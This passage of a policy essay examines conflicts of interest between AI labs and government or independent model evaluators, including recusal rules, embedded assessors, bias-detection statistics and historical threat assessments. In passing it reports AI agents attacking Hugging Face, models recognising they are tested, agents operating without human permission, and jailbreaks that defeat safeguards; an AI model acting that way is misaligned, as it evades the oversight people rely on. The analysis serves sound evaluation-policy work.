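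The statement counts against the simplest version of the capture story, in which a company recruits officials so that they keep quiet about danger. It also suggests that a reputation for severity didn't deter OpenAI, much as specialist law firms hired tough SEC lawyers. But it is weak evidence that Christiano's judgments of OpenAI are unbiased. He has long worried about losing control of AI, so the warning may reflect his general leaning. It also covers the whole industry, while favoritism would appear in comparisons between OpenAI and its competitors. Christiano could give high risk estimates for every lab and still give OpenAI slightly lower ones than it deserved.

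A grave public warning may even help the company, because it makes the technology sound powerful and OpenAI can cite its appointment of a critic as evidence that it takes safety seriously. The foundation's announcement did this when it praised him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The warning can still be sincere, and his independence will be easier to judge if the committee ever has to decide whether to delay a profitable model.

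### Conflict rules for AI staff

No federal law specifically governs moves between AI labs and testing bodies, so the general rules on officials' finances and later jobs apply. These rules cover current conflicts of interest more thoroughly than future ones.

| Rule | What it restricts | What it leaves open to an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 208, a criminal law | Working on a matter that would affect one's own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, an organization one helps run or a company with which one is discussing a job | Testing a company's models while hoping for a job there, before any talks begin |
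| Federal impartiality rules | Working on matters involving an employer one left within the past year, if a reasonable person would doubt one's fairness | Testing the old employer's models after a year, or earlier with the agency's permission |
| 18 U.S.C. 207, a criminal law | Representing someone else to the government on a specific matter one handled in office, for life; for senior officials, also lobbying the old agency for a year | Joining a lab right after testing its models, and advising it behind the scenes |
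| Procurement Integrity Act | Taking pay from a contractor for a year after playing a key part in a contract worth over $10 million | Joining a lab after testing its models under an unpaid agreement |
| Section 1045 of the 2018 defense authorization law | Lobbying on Defense Department matters for one or two years after leaving, for generals, admirals and civilians of similar rank | Nearly everything, since evaluators rarely hold such ranks |

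Section 208 probably explains much of Christiano's recusal. The law treats an organization's financial interests as its directors' own, so a director of the OpenAI Foundation can't do government work that would directly affect the foundation's stake in OpenAI. Testing a competitor's model might have such an effect. A lawyer could argue that the link is too indirect, but Christiano avoids the question by recusing himself from all evaluations.

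Another problem for researchers who come from labs is that the labs often pay them partly in shares. The Department of Defense's *Cautionary Guidance and Disqualification* (2025) tells employees that they have a conflict if they, their spouse and their minor children together own more than $15,000 of stock in a company. An exemption lets people with smaller holdings work on matters involving the company, but only if the shares are publicly traded. Shares in a private lab can create a conflict however little they are worth, and the owner may need the company's permission to sell them. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which should eventually make it easier for its former employees to sell and take government jobs.

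CAISI evaluators must report their financial interests within 30 days of starting work and every year after that. The report is confidential, so ethics officials can check it against the evaluator's assignments but outside researchers can't. Publishing a list of the companies each evaluator is recused from would let outsiders see the conflicts without seeing anyone's finances.

The limits on jobs after government are looser. As a former army secretary, Driscoll can't lobby his old department for a year, but he can advise OpenAI on what the army needs, and his work with allied governments largely falls outside the ban. Nakasone, a retired four-star general, could join OpenAI's board four months after leaving the NSA because the law restricted his lobbying but not his employment. Section 207's one-year ban on contacting an old agency mostly applies to people paid above a salary threshold, which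 most evaluators probably don't reach.

In Britain, former officials need permission for many outside jobs in the two years after they leave. Until the government abolished it in October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments reviewed the moves of former ministers and the most senior civil servants, but it could not punish anyone who ignored its advice. One of its last cases was Sunak's job with Anthropic, which it approved on condition that he not lobby the government for two years after leaving office. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now reviews the moves of former ministers, who can now lose their severance pay for a serious breach. The Civil Service Commission reviews those of the most senior officials.

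Departments still decide most other cases, and can delay a move or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying. The most junior staff need to apply only if their work could create a conflict. The Cabinet Office has therefore been responsible for these decisions for most UK AISI testers since July 2026, when it took over the institute from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It now also depends on the labs' goodwill for access to their models. It may not want to offend a lab by blocking its new recruit, or to discourage future applicants by making the institute hard to leave.

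The American and British rules mostly take effect once someone has a tie to a company, has started discussing a job or has left office. But patent examiners favored likely employers before they could have known who would hire them. Testing bodies could catch such favoritism by reviewing a departing evaluator's last year of work, as the Federal Reserve does with its examiners, provided they keep the original test records and find out where the evaluator has gone.

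## Joint evaluations of AI models

In a joint evaluation, a government body tests an AI model with the developer's cooperation. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Without records of who worked on which model, outsiders can't tell whether ties to a lab biased any of these evaluations. But developers and evaluators have described enough of the process to show where ties could distort a result or inside knowledge could improve it.

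### From the agreement to the published result

The process starts with a voluntary agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the total to five in May 2026. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, joint research, and work in classified settings.

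An official who used to work for one of the five labs could make that lab's agreement better or worse. Labs save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its training, and their own staff may use a model long before the public does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses dangers that arise earlier. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official from a lab would know to ask for earlier checkpoints, but might also find the lab's reasons for refusing more persuasive than an outsider would.

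The developer then often gives CAISI a version with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses to discuss them. An evaluator who knows the lab's engineers can probably get this version sooner and find out exactly how it differs from the ordinary one. But if the evaluator trusts the engineers because they are former colleagues, he or she may not check whether it is as capable as the version the lab uses internally.

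The choice of tests limits what an evaluation can find. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR wanted to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities but couldn't do so without more hard tasks (METR, 2026). It still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. When tests are too easy to set a limit, the assessment depends more on the evaluator's judgment and the company's evidence, so any tie between the two would matter more.

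An evaluator who used to work for the developer might know which dangers the developer's own tests neglect, or might reuse tests that the developer has had time to prepare for. CAISI has some protection against a narrow choice of tests because evaluators from other agencies can take part and, according to NIST, the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, regularly gives feedback. These people are less likely to have worked for a lab, though they may have loyalties to their own agencies.

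Evaluators next try to draw out the model's abilities, which they call elicitation. They can give the model better tools, rewrite its instructions or let it try more often. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model breaks into a test network in 10% of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^k

The chance that the model succeeds at least once is 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and 96% with thirty. An evaluator who stops after one attempt will probably report that the model failed, and the report will be accurate about that attempt.

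UK AISI's published work illustrates how much effort matters in testing. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a way around safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. They needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A tester who gave up after an hour would have concluded that the second model's safeguards held.

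An evaluator's ties to a developer could do the most harm at this stage, because stopping early doesn't require a false statement that others could detect. This is also where expertise could help most, since someone who helped build a model may know which tools and instructions bring out its best performance. If evaluators logged the hours they spent and the methods they tried on each developer's models, others could check for unequal effort.

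Interpreting the results also requires judgment. A flawed test may produce an alarming score, and a model may get a reassuring score because it detected that it was being tested. An evaluator who used to work for the model's developer may be better at recognizing both problems, or may be too quick to accept the explanation that favors the company.

At the last step, publication, an evaluator's need for future access can affect what readers learn. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. No company could veto the report, but each could redact non-public information about itself and could have dropped out partway through without METR telling the public.

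METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected these terms and some of its smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier lab employees, but it does use significant free access to the companies' models. Its admission is therefore good evidence that needing access can soften a report even when the companies don't pay the evaluator. Avoiding comparisons between companies also makes favoritism harder to detect, because detecting it requires comparing how each lab was treated.

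### Developers and outsiders on the same models

Researchers can look for bias by comparing a developer's, a government body's and an independent evaluator's conclusions about the same model, but all three have rarely published comparable findings. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got around the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. They published this even though Anthropic, which had signed its testing agreement only three months earlier, could have refused them access the next time.

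Most of the recent comparisons are between Anthropic and METR. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR later updated its review, anticipating changes to Anthropic's report, so the outside criticism seems to have had some effect.

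METR and Anthropic disagreed again over Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Part of the disagreement was about wording. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than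 "less than two."

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but the wording hid how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. An outsider checking only for consistency would have missed this. A former employee working for a government testing body could favor a lab by wording findings in the same way, so reviewers need to compare the published wording with the underlying numbers.

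These disagreements are weak evidence about whether career ties bias risk assessment. Anthropic's staff have an interest in how their own models look, and METR could have been too severe. Still, METR's dependence on Anthropic for access didn't prevent it from criticizing the company.

METR's review of another part of the August report is harder to interpret. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. The veto may still have influenced the review, because reviewers who know that a company can block their work may be more careful about what they write.

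### Why CAISI publishes more about Chinese models

CAISI's detailed public reports have mainly concerned Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American models. It found that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost and security. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In 2026 CAISI also assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

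The DeepSeek report used American models as a baseline, so readers learned how they compared with DeepSeek's but much less about how dangerous they were in themselves. The center gave no results for individual models when it announced its total of more than 40 evaluations. The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet show that the center was once willing to publish unfavorable findings about a named American product.

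An evaluator might have friends and future employers at American labs but none at DeepSeek, which could explain the difference. There are also other possible causes. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the center can test them without getting the company's permission, signing a confidentiality agreement or risking its future access. A detailed report on an unreleased American model could reveal trade secrets or show attackers a weakness that hasn't been fixed.

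Another likely reason is the center's mandate, which singles out foreign systems for scrutiny. Political leaders can also use unfavorable findings about Chinese products, as when the commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as evidence that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The findings may still be right, because wording alone can't easily explain a wide gap in compliance with malicious requests.

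These explanations account for the pattern at least as well as staff ties do. A partial test would be how the center reports on American models that anyone can download. OpenAI has released some, and the center needs no more permission to examine them than to examine DeepSeek's. If it published equally detailed reports on them, confidentiality would probably explain most of the difference; otherwise, the mandate or politics would be more likely. The mandate applies to all the center's evaluators, so a researcher would have to compare them with one another to detect the effect of ties.

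### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent groups have recently begun working inside the labs as assessors. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said evaluators need expertise and must be independent, meaning they shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

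Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes the other terms. The team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

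Anthropic likened the METR team to the resident examiners regulators place inside large banks. Like those examiners, the team could grow close to the people it sees every day. But Anthropic, unlike a bank, could presumably end the arrangement.

A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and too many personal ties to the people it would assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to recuse itself.

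The point about authority is sound, and the social ties are a weakness, whichever way they bias METR's judgment. But METR has since disputed whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold, which an evaluator with no independence would not do.

Restrictions on publication may be a greater problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after the announcement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a broader right than it had described in October. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could describe the important omissions, so readers know that much of the evidence is missing.

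A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of December 4, 2026, to give the committee the full report. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's finding that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. White also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee had no good way to find out whether METR's staff had favored Anthropic or been too severe.

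OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access as well. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three evaluate AI models, and Goodfire studies their inner workings.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff members will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce will study OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

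Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that falls short of employee-like access. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Screening could exclude people with improper ties, but also people known for being difficult. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests during the pilot, and Transluce will report publicly what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

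*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's account of its publication rights. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

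| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
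| Publication | No company veto; METR may criticize redactions | Two reports; employees' remarks need confirmation or independent evidence | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI's safety committee gets the full findings |

Transluce's full findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have a role in the organization under assessment. This is better than letting managers suppress a warning, but it doesn't give the government or the public an independent check.

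Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that money isn't Goodfire's only motive. Even so, a company that might one day sell itself to the firm it assesses has an incentive to stay on good terms with it, much like an evaluator hoping for a job there, and restricting employees' next jobs wouldn't remove that incentive.

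### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI's agreements followed a dispute over contact with outside evaluators. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had acted within OpenAI's norms and worried that the dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to work with outsiders.

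All three had moved between organizations that develop or test AI. Wang had interned at OpenAI, led a team at UK AISI, and returned to OpenAI in 2025 to help lead its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's assessors. Korbak had worked at Anthropic and was METR's technical contact at OpenAI when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack.

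According to the letter, Korbak tried to follow the company's policies on outside contact while it was still developing them. Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and worked with the knowledge of board members and senior executives. Wang had authorized access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. The three denied leaking to the press. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

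In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The company said evaluators could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance and could seek official statements about what they had learned informally. Critics told NPR that only two of the four evaluator groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Korbak said OpenAI was quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

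The letter gives only the side of the researchers, who have an interest in making the dismissals look unjustified, so it can't establish whether they broke a rule. Their fear about the effect on colleagues is plausible either way, because people who don't know which conversations are allowed tend to avoid them. The November restrictions are consistent with that fear, but the dismissals didn't necessarily cause them, since worry about leaks could have led the company to do both.

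The dispute shows why the information channel is valuable to evaluators and why companies distrust it. An insider who knows an evaluator's work can point out the relevant record within minutes, but the same relationship could expose a trade secret to a competitor. A company could protect itself by naming the employees who may talk to evaluators and keeping a log of contacts, as long as other employees can still raise concerns privately. Requiring managers to approve every conversation would protect secrets better, but it would also let managers hide problems from evaluators.

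### How many evaluations it would take to find a bias

Even with good records, a moderate bias could be hard to detect. In the following invented example, assessors score models on a 10-point hazard scale, and a "tied" assessor is one who used to work for one of the developers.

| Assessors | Models from the tied assessors' former employer | Other labs' models |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 5.0 | 6.4 |
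| Untied | 6.0 | 6.2 |

As before, the estimated effect of the tie is the difference between two differences:

(5.0 − 6.0) − (6.4 − 6.2) = −1.2 points

To find out whether the difference is just chance, a researcher needs enough assessments in each of the table's four cells. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and are independent of each other. For an 80% chance of detecting the bias, using the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the number needed in each cell is

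4 × 2² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 1.2² ≈ 88

The first 4 appears because all four averages contribute random error. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% limit and the 80% chance of detection. The total is 352 assessments, almost nine times the 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had reported by May 2026. With 40 assessments split equally among the cells, the researcher would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the bias, so finding none would be very weak evidence that the evaluators were fair.

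The bias in this example is also large, at 0.6 standard deviations. The inflation of credit ratings described earlier was closer to a tenth of a standard deviation. A researcher would need more than 3,000 assessments in each cell to detect a bias that small, and CAISI is unlikely ever to have that many.

A better design needs far fewer evaluations. Much of the variation in scores comes from the models themselves, since some are more dangerous than others. If a tied and an untied assessor score every model separately, the difference between their scores removes that variation. Suppose the two assessors' scores have a correlation of 0.75. The variance of the difference is then 2 × 2² × (1 − 0.75) = 2, and the number of evaluations needed for each group of models is

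2 × 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 1.2² ≈ 22

In total, 44 evaluations would be needed, 22 of models from the tied assessors' former employers and 22 of models from other labs. That is close to the number CAISI had already completed. In practice CAISI would need more, because a few assessors would each score many models, so their scores would not be fully independent. It may also have too few assessors with ties to the right companies. Even so, a second score for each evaluation would reveal more than several years of extra testing under the present system.

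This design would reveal bias only in how assessors interpret results. If both assessors read the same log from a tester who stopped after one attempt, they might agree on a misleading score. A second team would have to repeat some of the tests to reveal bias in the testing itself.

### Safeguards that suit AI testing

Recusal by developer is the simplest protection, and it makes sense for people with a current stake in a lab, such as shares, a role or a job offer. It is less suitable for everyone who has ever worked at one of the five developers. The government would lose the people who know each lab's models best, and those people could still mark down a competitor. Blanket recusal would also leave the top left cell of the table empty, so nobody could find out whether former employees were biased.

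Mixed teams can use what a developer's former employees know while limiting their influence on the assessment. A former employee could advise on which checkpoints to request, which tests to run and how to draw out the model's abilities. A colleague without ties to the developer would decide when the team had tried hard enough and would approve the wording. Both should write down their judgments separately before discussing them, because people tend to move toward the first estimate they see, as the agents did in Moore and colleagues' experiments.

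Random assignment would stop a manager or developer from choosing a friendly evaluator. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it works best with independent pay and repeat measurements, which a government testing body could provide fairly easily. A small office can't assign people entirely at random, since a biologist can't replace a hacking expert, but it could draw at random from the qualified people who have no current stake. An embedded program could do the same if the lab screened a pool of assessors for security and someone else drew the names. OpenAI's right to approve each Transluce assessor gives the company much more control than that arrangement would.

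Of these safeguards, blind second readings probably give the most benefit for the effort. A second assessor would score the test logs with the names of the developer and the first assessor removed, though an experienced reader might still recognize a model from its style. The second assessor would also need to run some new tests, in case the first hadn't tried hard enough. An office without the resources to repeat every evaluation should choose the repeats at random and include evaluations that found nothing alarming.

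None of these measures protects against an entire organization going easy on developers to keep its access. To prevent this, evaluators need the right to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, and to say what the developer redacted and whether the missing evidence mattered. METR had most of these rights in November, but Parliament still couldn't check its work, so an unredacted copy of the report should go to a body that doesn't depend on the developer. UK AISI has the expertise, but it relies on the labs for access and helps fund METR, so it would be an imperfect choice. A panel of security-cleared auditors with no role in negotiating access would be more independent. CAISI's evaluations need the same protection from its political superiors, who have at least as much power over what it publishes as any lab does.

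## Threat assessments made by labs and security agencies together

In a threat-assessment partnership, labs and security agencies pool their evidence about what an adversary, such as a Chinese AI company, a foreign spy service or a terrorist group, is planning. These assessments are harder to check than a model test, which CAISI can run again if someone doubts the result. Adversaries hide much of what they do, and the agencies keep much of the evidence secret. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was right, because if an attack never comes, the warning may have been wrong or may have helped prevent the attack.

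A lab wants evaluators to find its own models safe, but it can gain from alarm about a foreign threat, which can lead to contracts for the lab or export controls that hold back its rivals. The agency may gain from alarm too, so neither partner has much incentive to question an exaggerated estimate.

### The 1976 Team B exercise

In August 1975, a board of outside advisers on intelligence proposed to President Ford that, as an experiment, outside experts study the secret data behind the National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' joint forecasts. Its members thought the agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Two of the three outside panels studied technical questions. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet leaders' aims.

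The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led Team B, whose other members and advisers included retired generals, former ambassadors and serving officials. Team B acknowledged in *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) that the organizers had deliberately chosen people "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members had at most twelve weeks to read the material and write their report.

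Team B argued that the official estimators had assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans, who regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. It believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the danger might peak as early as 1980 to 1983. It warned that within ten years the Soviet Union might expect to be strong enough to challenge the West directly.

Ten years later, Mikhail Gorbachev was leading a weakening Soviet Union and proposing radical disarmament. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and arms negotiator, compared Team B's claims with later evidence in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. He concluded that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimate had been wrong, and that its specific corrections had always made the threat look bigger. Team B described a relentless military buildup just after Soviet leaders had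 cut back the rate of military spending, and they did not raise it for the next nine years. The team also treated the lack of evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound as ominous, and by that reasoning no evidence could have reassured it.

Garthoff had worked on the kind of estimates that Team B attacked, so he was not a neutral judge. But anyone can check the numbers, and they show that official estimates were sometimes much too high and sometimes much too low.

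| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet heavy bombers, official projections of 1955 to 1957 | 700 to 800 | Never more than 150, plus about 50 tankers |
| Intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1965, US Air Force in June 1961 | Up to 1,150 | 209 |
| Intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1970, official estimate of 1964 | 400 to 700 | 1,371 |
| Backfire bombers by 1984, Team B in 1976 | 500 | 235 |

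The 1964 estimate was far too low, and similar errors continued for several years, so the advisers had good reason to ask for a second opinion. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued in his separate views in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) that if the question was why past estimates had been too mild, it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them.

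The committee thought the choice of members had "predetermined" Team B's result. It also found the two technical panels had done better, because their members and the agencies' analysts had learned from each other. Those panels had narrower questions, which data could help settle. The agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate Soviet intentions with famous outsiders, and neither side changed its view much.

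Moynihan's argument justifies asking a one-sided panel to make the strongest case against an official view, but not treating that case as the best estimate. A bigger panel wouldn't have helped, because adding members who share an opinion averages out their random errors but leaves the opinion as strong as before. Recusal wouldn't have helped either, because the organizers chose the members for their known opinions, not for a job or a financial stake. The organizers could have asked another panel to argue that the Soviet threat was smaller than the agencies believed. Garthoff thought the country had needed a more imaginative "Team C", which might have considered that the Soviet Union could change course.

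The missile forecasts of 1957 to 1961 are a better example of institutional ties. The US Air Force, which flew America's bombers and was building its long-range missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower estimates that were closer to the truth. Each service's estimates suited its own interests, so the accuracy of the army and navy doesn't prove they were disinterested. The State Department didn't buy missiles, yet its analysts' estimates were nearly as high as the air force's. Poor information and a habit of assuming the worst must therefore explain part of the error.

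### Anthropic's council, nuclear safeguards and Gold Eagle

Some of the best-known partnerships on AI hardly assess threats. Anthropic set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. According to Constantin, its members include the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA. ExecutiveBiz reported that the council would help Anthropic find uses for its AI in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and science, and expand its government partnerships. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, the company seemed to be securing its place in a lucrative market.

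The council could still affect how Anthropic judges threats. Former intelligence officials may correct engineers' naive ideas about foreign spies, or they may teach the company which dangers the US government rewards companies for raising. An outsider would need to know what the council advised and whether later events supported that advice to tell these effects apart.

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, is closer to a real pooling of knowledge. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the agency had developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations with Anthropic's AI models about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. The work combined the agency's knowledge of which questions would suggest that someone was trying to build a bomb with the company's knowledge of what its users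 ask. Anthropic said the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

Even an accurate classifier can make a threat look larger than it is. Suppose, in an invented example, that users have a million conversations about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce

0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 95 + 9,999 = 10,094 flags

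Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be a real danger. A company could truthfully tell Congress that it had flagged 10,000 conversations about nuclear weapons, but the number would be very misleading. To correct this, officials would have to publish how many of those conversations were still worrying after an expert had read them.

On July 14, 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI models have become very good at finding. The Treasury Department runs it with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and makers of open-source software take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The officials in charge include the director of the NSA, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation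 Platform Takes Flight*. They are supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, verify reported flaws, and decide which to fix first. The White House did not name CAISI as one of the agencies developing the clearinghouse, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

A software flaw is much easier to verify than Soviet intentions, because a second engineer can try to reproduce it. Bias is therefore more likely to affect how assessors rank flaws than whether they accept them as real. A lab may want officials to rank the flaws its model found as the most serious, and an official who used to work there might agree too readily. The NSA also spies on foreign computers, so it may prefer to leave some flaws unrepaired.

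| Arrangement | Who supplies the evidence | Who judges it | Who can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory council | Former officials, from experience | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Nuclear classifier | NNSA on warning signs; Anthropic on conversations | Both during development; Anthropic in daily use | Anthropic, except for classified details |
| Gold Eagle | Companies, software developers and agencies | Officials from the Treasury and the defense and cybersecurity agencies | The government has not made this clear |

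Outsiders know little about how Gold Eagle works in practice. It was not open to the public at its launch, and McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* noted that it remained to be seen how the initiative would operate. A public list of fixed flaws, with each flaw's report date, first ranking and any later attacks, would let researchers check the rankings without helping hackers.

### The accusation that Chinese companies copied American models

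Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a cheaper version of their own model. On September 8, 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale and against the owners' terms of use. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

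The NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal agency that protects civilian computer networks, made the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or short pieces of text, since late 2024. They also described how the companies hid behind resellers and "transfer stations", which pass on requests so that the American lab can't see where they come from.

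American labs had made similar accusations before the White House did. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), which covers the White House's April memo on the subject, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both blamed Chinese companies earlier in the year. According to Just Security, Google had documented attempts to copy its Gemini models, and Microsoft researchers had noticed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI as early as 2024.

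Outsiders can't tell how much of the agencies' evidence came from the labs. A lab's records can show which accounts sent suspicious requests, but not what the users did with the answers. The agencies also named the Chinese models that the answers helped to train, which would require sources inside the Chinese companies, published Chinese documents, or telltale similarities between the models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which described increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. This is good support for the basic accusation because it doesn't rely on the labs or the agencies.

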